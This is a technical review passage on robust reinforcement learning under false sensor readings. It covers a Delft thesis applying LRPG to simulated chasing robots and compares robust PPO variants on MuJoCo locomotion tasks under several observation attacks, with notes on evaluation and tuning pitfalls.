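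De Gooijer's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Efficient Communication in Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), applied LRPG to simulated robots with continuous states. Daniel Jarne Ornia and Manuel Mazo, who co-wrote the LRPG paper, were among the supervisors, so the test is not fully independent. Two robots learn to chase a third using MADDPG, an extension of the DDPG algorithm to several agents. They send each other their positions by radio, and the thesis aimed to reduce the number of messages. A robot that skips a message leaves its partner with an outdated position, which is a kind of false reading.

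De Gooijer first trained a policy on the robustness term alone. The robots either moved in one direction for ever or stood still, whatever happened around them. LRPG's theory predicts this behaviour for a policy that ignores reward, and it also occurred with neural networks.

For the full method, de Gooijer switched on the robustness term after about a tenth of training, because this task gives rewards more often than MiniGrid does. The table shows the chasers' average return over 1,000 runs.

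| Test condition | Ordinary MADDPG | LRPG, uniform | LRPG, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 24.2 | 28.1 | 32.3 |
| Uniform noise | 1.6 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Gaussian noise | −63.2 | −47.8 | −27.8 |

Both LRPG policies beat the ordinary one in every row, even without noise, but none of the policies is robust in absolute terms. The policy trained with Gaussian design noise still loses 60 points under Gaussian noise. Under uniform noise it loses 29 points, more than the ordinary policy's 23, and stays ahead only because it scored higher without noise. De Gooijer trained one policy with each kernel, so chance in training could account for some of these differences.

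The thesis is also a poor test of the tolerance. In de Gooijer's printed algorithm, the threshold follows the average of the last 25 values of the training loss instead of staying at the best value. If performance declines slowly, the threshold declines with it. The printed rule has the wrong sign for a loss, since it raises the weight on the main objective when performance improves.

De Gooijer then moved the chasers to Webots, a more realistic robot simulator, without further training. The ordinary policy's return fell from 24.2 to 21.8, while the return of the LRPG policy with Gaussian design noise fell from 32.3 to 17.0. De Gooijer concluded that LRPG doesn't help with the move from a simple simulator to a realistic one. LRPG prepares a policy for false readings, but Webots changes how the robots move. The two policies scored almost the same in a simulator of intermediate realism, but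 de Gooijer gives those results little weight because extra training had made both policies worse.

LRPG did help with the original problem of radio messages. In all three simulators, chasers with the LRPG policy could match the return of ordinary chasers while sending fewer messages.

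## What robustness costs on simulated locomotion tasks

Most studies of false sensor readings test their methods on walking and running robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine. Their tables usually list each method's score with and without an attack, so readers can compare how much a method loses when there is no attack with how much it gains under one.

### Four robots and a limit on the error

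Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. The policy receives 11 numbers as input for Hopper, 17 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 for Ant. Reward comes mainly from moving forward. A score is the average total reward per episode without discounting, so it only roughly tracks the discounted return that the algorithms maximise.

At every step, the attacker may change each number in the reading by up to a fixed radius. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives the usual values as 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. The program first puts all the readings on a common scale, so these values are not in metres or degrees.

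A single radius treats every sensor as equally unreliable. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) instead evaluates trained agents with a separate limit for each number in the reading.

An agent's score under one size of attack is also a poor guide to its score under larger attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained agents for the Atari game *RoadRunner* to withstand changes of one grey level in 255. Under an attack of that size, their method scored 49,456 and another method, RADIAL, scored 45,990. Under an attack of three grey levels, their method's score fell to 28,588, while RADIAL's fell only to 42,162.

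### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Recent studies use six attacks:

- The random attack adds uniform noise within the radius.
- The critic attack uses a value estimate to look for a reading that leads the agent to a bad action.
- Maximal action difference (MAD) looks for the reading that changes the policy's action most.
- Robust Sarsa (RS) learns a new Q-function for the finished policy and uses it to choose harmful readings.
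- SA-RL trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's total reward, as ATLA does during training.
- PA-AD divides this task in two. One part learns which action would do the most harm, and the other finds a permitted reading that pushes the agent towards it.

The score under any one attack is an upper limit on what the policy earns in the worst case, because another permitted attack may do more damage. Zhang and colleagues showed how large the difference can be in their 2021 work on learned adversaries:

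| Attack | HalfCheetah, PPO | HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | Ant, PPO | Ant, SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 3,632 | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random | 5,486 | 3,619 | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Critic | 5,761 | 3,589 | 4,934 | 4,805 |
| MAD | 1,836 | 3,624 | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| RS | 489 | 3,283 | 268 | 3,412 |
| SA-RL | −660 | 3,028 | −872 | 2,511 |

On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO scores about 2,000 points higher than SA-PPO under the random and critic attacks, but 3,688 points lower under the learned adversary.

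In their 2020 work on SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues explain that the critic attack is often weak because it relies on the critic from training, which may be inaccurate. PPO's critic also estimates the value of states, not actions, so an attacker who minimises that estimate finds a reading that looks like a bad state, but the agent's response to it may be harmless in the true state.

Policies that seemed robust can score much lower under newer attacks. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, SA-PPO scored at least 2,775 on Walker2d under the first five attacks but 997 under PA-AD. PA-AD isn't always the strongest attack, though. On Hopper, WocaR-PPO scored lower under RS (1,171) than under PA-AD (2,124). Researchers therefore report the lowest score across all the attacks they try, referred to below as the attacked score.

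A test can also favour the method that trained on the same attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compared ATLA-PPO, which trains against SA-RL, with a version that trains against PA-AD. Each did better than the other under the attack it had trained against, but the PA-AD version had the higher average across all attacks.

All six attacks are limited to readings within the same radius. *RoAd-RL* (2026) presents a library for such evaluations and describes attacks that are harder to detect because their disturbance stays consistent from step to step.

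### Scores from 2021

The 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest because they predate PA-AD. The table gives scores with and without attack at the usual radii. The last column shows results for ATLA combined with SA-PPO's penalty and a policy with memory.

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA-PPO | ATLA-PPO, penalty and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
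| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

The next table subtracts PPO's scores from those of each robust method, again giving the undisturbed score first.

| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA-PPO | ATLA-PPO, penalty and memory |
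|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +538 / +440 | −608 / +340 | +124 / +1,136 |
| Walker2d | +15 / +1,822 | −1,334 / +1,127 | −630 / +2,153 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,485 / +3,688 | −1,700 / +2,830 | −960 / +5,466 |
| Ant | −1,395 / +3,383 | −793 / +905 | −328 / +4,637 |

On HalfCheetah without disturbances, SA-PPO scored 49% lower than PPO. The combined method scored 13% lower than PPO and was also much more robust than SA-PPO, so most of SA-PPO's loss was not necessary for robustness. Memory alone doesn't explain the improvement, since ordinary PPO with memory scored −886 under attack.

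When Zhang and colleagues raised SA-PPO's penalty weight to 1 on Hopper, its undisturbed score fell to 1,436, and it still did worse under attack than their ATLA agents.

### Scores from 2025

Li, Zhang and colleagues retrained the older methods and compared them with CAR-PPO, which applies their theory about maximum error to PPO. CAR-PPO gives more weight to the visited states where a false reading would damage PPO's objective most. Li, Lv and colleagues later used the same baselines to test BAR-PPO, the PPO version of BARPO. Its adversary chooses the reading that changes the action most, which may not be the one that lowers the return most.

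In the table, the numbers in brackets are differences from PPO. CAR-PPO has two versions, which search for harmful readings in different ways. The table shows the version its developers found better overall.

| Robot | Test | PPO | SA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | BAR-PPO | CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Undisturbed | 3,081 | 3,518 (+437) | 3,629 (+548) | 3,684 (+603) | 3,711 (+630) |
| Hopper | Attacked | 79 | 1,286 (+1,207) | 1,171 (+1,092) | 1,340 (+1,261) | 1,652 (+1,573) |
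| Walker2d | Undisturbed | 4,622 | 4,875 (+253) | 4,226 (−396) | 4,732 (+110) | 4,755 (+133) |
| Walker2d | Attacked | 336 | 997 (+661) | 1,064 (+728) | 2,699 (+2,363) | 4,303 (+3,967) |
| HalfCheetah | Undisturbed | 5,048 | 4,780 (−268) | 4,723 (−325) | 4,837 (−211) | 5,053 (+5) |
| HalfCheetah | Attacked | −213 | 1,443 (+1,656) | 2,270 (+2,483) | 3,181 (+3,394) | 4,860 (+5,073) |
| Ant | Undisturbed | 5,381 | 5,367 (−14) | 4,069 (−1,312) | 5,024 (−357) | 5,029 (−352) |
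| Ant | Attacked | −3,107 | 2,355 (+5,462) | 1,830 (+4,937) | 2,825 (+5,932) | 3,099 (+6,206) |

The BAR-PPO study gives PPO's undisturbed Walker2d score as 4,662 instead of 4,622, which hardly affects the comparison. Its main table omits CAR-PPO, which scores higher than BAR-PPO under attack on all four robots.

On Hopper, every robust method in the table raised the undisturbed score, by 14% to 20%. The standard deviation between episodes was 638 points for PPO and 20 for BAR-PPO, which suggests that the PPO agent sometimes fell early. In the 2020 work on SA-PPO, the undisturbed score on a simulated humanoid rose by a similar amount, from 5,271 to 6,624. As in the tests of RARL, ordinary training must have failed to find the best undisturbed policy.

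The drop in undisturbed score is clearer on Ant, where CAR-PPO and BAR-PPO each lost about 7% and WocaR-PPO lost 24%. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, which introduced WocaR, had reported competitive undisturbed scores.

A method can look more robust because it has less reward to lose. In Li, Lv and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, plain adversarial training lost 24% of its undisturbed score under attack, while BAR-PPO lost 34%. But BAR-PPO earned 3,181 points under attack, while the adversarially trained agent earned only 1,079.

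Much of the reward lost to plain adversarial training can be recovered. When Li, Lv and colleagues added the ordinary PPO objective to it, the HalfCheetah score without an attack rose from 1,412 to 4,997. Compared with this combined objective, BAR-PPO scored 3% less without an attack and almost three times as much under attack.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adjusts the adversary, weakening it in states where a strong attack would leave the agent too little achievable return. For example, if the agent can earn 100 from a state without an attack and 40 under the strongest one, and the designer chooses to preserve half the gap, the adversary must leave a return of 70 achievable. The paper reports that intermediate settings preserved performance without disturbances and did better than training with a fixed attack radius.

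### How much depends on tuning

CAR-PPO's results vary sharply with a setting that controls how strongly training concentrates on the worst states. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three values on each robot:

| Robot | Attacked score, low value | Middle value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 601 | 1,103 | 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 1,098 | 4,303 | 1,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,354 | 2,991 | 4,860 |
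| Ant | 3,197 | 2,776 | 3,099 |

The main results use the best value on every robot except Ant. On Walker2d, the other two values would have put CAR-PPO well behind BAR-PPO, and they lowered the undisturbed score from 4,755 to 3,247 and 3,400. An engineer who can't test a policy against strong attacks would struggle to find the right value.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this problem by adjusting the penalty weight during training. Two of their methods, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, maximise nominal return while limiting the loss under attack:

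$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

Here $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy's behaviour under the strongest attack, $\pi_k$ is the current policy, and $\eta$ is the permitted loss as a share of the current policy's return. RaC enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier, as LRPG does, but it limits the loss that an attack can cause rather than the loss of nominal return. A policy that has a low return with or without an attack can therefore satisfy RaC's limit.

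The program can't measure the strongest attack during training, so it limits an upper bound on the loss instead. Andam and colleagues derive these bounds partly by correcting the constant in SA-PPO's original bound. The corrected constant matches the one from the argument with two copies of the robot.

They tested on three robots at the usual radii. The table gives undisturbed and attacked scores, where the attacks are RS, SA-RL and PA-AD.

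| Robot | SA-PPO | WocaR, no penalty | WocaR with SA penalty | RaC-SA | RaC-Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 3,317 / 596 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 2,617 / 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 / 401 | 6,403 / 185 | 4,800 / 4,444 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 5,666 / −89 | 4,786 / 4,397 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 5,903 / 3,728 |

Andam and colleagues don't list ordinary PPO in their table, so readers can't tell how much reward each method loses relative to it. Adding SA-PPO's penalty to WocaR lowered the undisturbed score by 5% on Hopper, 25% on Walker2d and 16% on HalfCheetah. It raised the score under attack by 555 points on Hopper, 4,259 on Walker2d and 4,486 on HalfCheetah. The original WocaR already included a similar penalty, so the column without it understates that method.

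RaC-SA scored higher than SA-PPO on HalfCheetah, both undisturbed and under attack. On Walker2d, its undisturbed score was 6% lower than SA-PPO's, but its score under attack was 3,465 points higher. On Hopper, its undisturbed score was 36% lower and its score under attack was no higher.

Setting $\eta$ didn't reliably limit the loss. Andam and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 50%, and matching scores show which value they used for each agent in their main table. RaC-SA lost 53% on Hopper with a limit of 20%, 33% on Walker2d with a limit of 10%, and 4% on HalfCheetah with a limit of 50%. RaC-Radial exceeded its limit on all three robots.

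The comparison is loose because the constraint applies to discounted return, while the scores are undiscounted. But the program also estimates the bound from visited states and omits some of the bound's terms, and Andam and colleagues prove that this can lead to violations. A limit on nominal loss is easier to check because checking it requires only ordinary runs.

### One method, three different scores

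Even with the same robot and radius, scores from different studies are hard to compare. These are the undisturbed and attacked scores for SA-PPO:

| Study | Agent reported | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Median of 21 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Median of 17 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 |
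| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | Best of those selected | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 |

The apparent loss of undisturbed performance from robust training also differs between studies. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's undisturbed score was 49% lower than PPO's in the 2021 study and 5% lower in the 2025 study. On Ant, it was 25% lower in 2021 and almost the same in 2025. Methods can therefore be ranked only within a study, or across studies that share baselines and attacks.

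One reason is that training results depend heavily on chance. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness. This prevents one lucky run from deciding the result. However, the score without an attack comes from that same agent and may be unusually high or low. The spread beside each score covers 50 episodes of that agent, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

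Andam and colleagues instead searched over training settings, kept the agents with good undisturbed scores, dropped those that did badly against 40 RS attackers, and reported the one that did best in the full attack test. Their scores show what a method can achieve after careful selection, but a typical training run may do worse. Because they used the full test to choose the agent, its score on that test is an optimistic estimate of how it would fare against new attacks.

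They also report an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes scores steadier but can hide occasional failures. If a robot scores 5,000 points in 80% of episodes and 500 in the rest, its ordinary mean is 4,100 and its interquartile mean is 5,000.

The number of attackers also matters, because a longer search is more likely to find a policy's weakness. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers for each method on each robot, which took about 1,382 processor-hours. Few researchers would have enough computing time to test every agent from every training run this way.

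### Changes outside the radius

A policy that withstands small errors in its readings may still fail when something else changes. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, presents evidence that adversarially trained agents can be less robust to natural changes than ordinary agents. Those agents played Atari games and chose actions from a learned Q-function, so the finding may not carry over to PPO on simulated robots. The MuJoCo studies above can't settle this, because all their attacks make small changes to the readings.

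Broader benchmarks, such as *Robust Gymnasium* and *RobustRLlib*, also disturb actions and dynamics, and in *RobustRLlib* the best method changed with the disturbance.

None of the MuJoCo tables for false sensor readings includes an agent trained on random sensor noise. The nearest comparison uses noise in the actions instead. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) trained PPO with random action noise, which it likens to domain randomisation. This agent beat ordinary PPO on nine of fifteen scores, five each from Ant, Walker2d and Hopper, but often by less than the spread in the scores. Random action noise therefore gave no consistent advantage, and the result doesn't show how training on sensor noise would compare with SA-PPO or CAR-PPO.

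### Applying a tolerance to the published scores

None of these tables includes LRPG or any other method that searches among near-optimal policies, but they can still be used to see which trained agents a designer would choose with a given tolerance for lost score. Suppose that, for each robot in the 2025 table, a designer considers only the agents whose undisturbed score is within 5% of the best, then picks the one with the highest score under attack.

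On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the designer would choose CAR-PPO, which is also the most robust agent when no agent is excluded. The tolerance changes the choice only on Ant, where it excludes CAR-PPO and BAR-PPO. The designer would then choose SA-PPO, which has an attacked score of 2,355. Raising the tolerance to 7% would admit CAR-PPO and increase the attacked score to 3,099.
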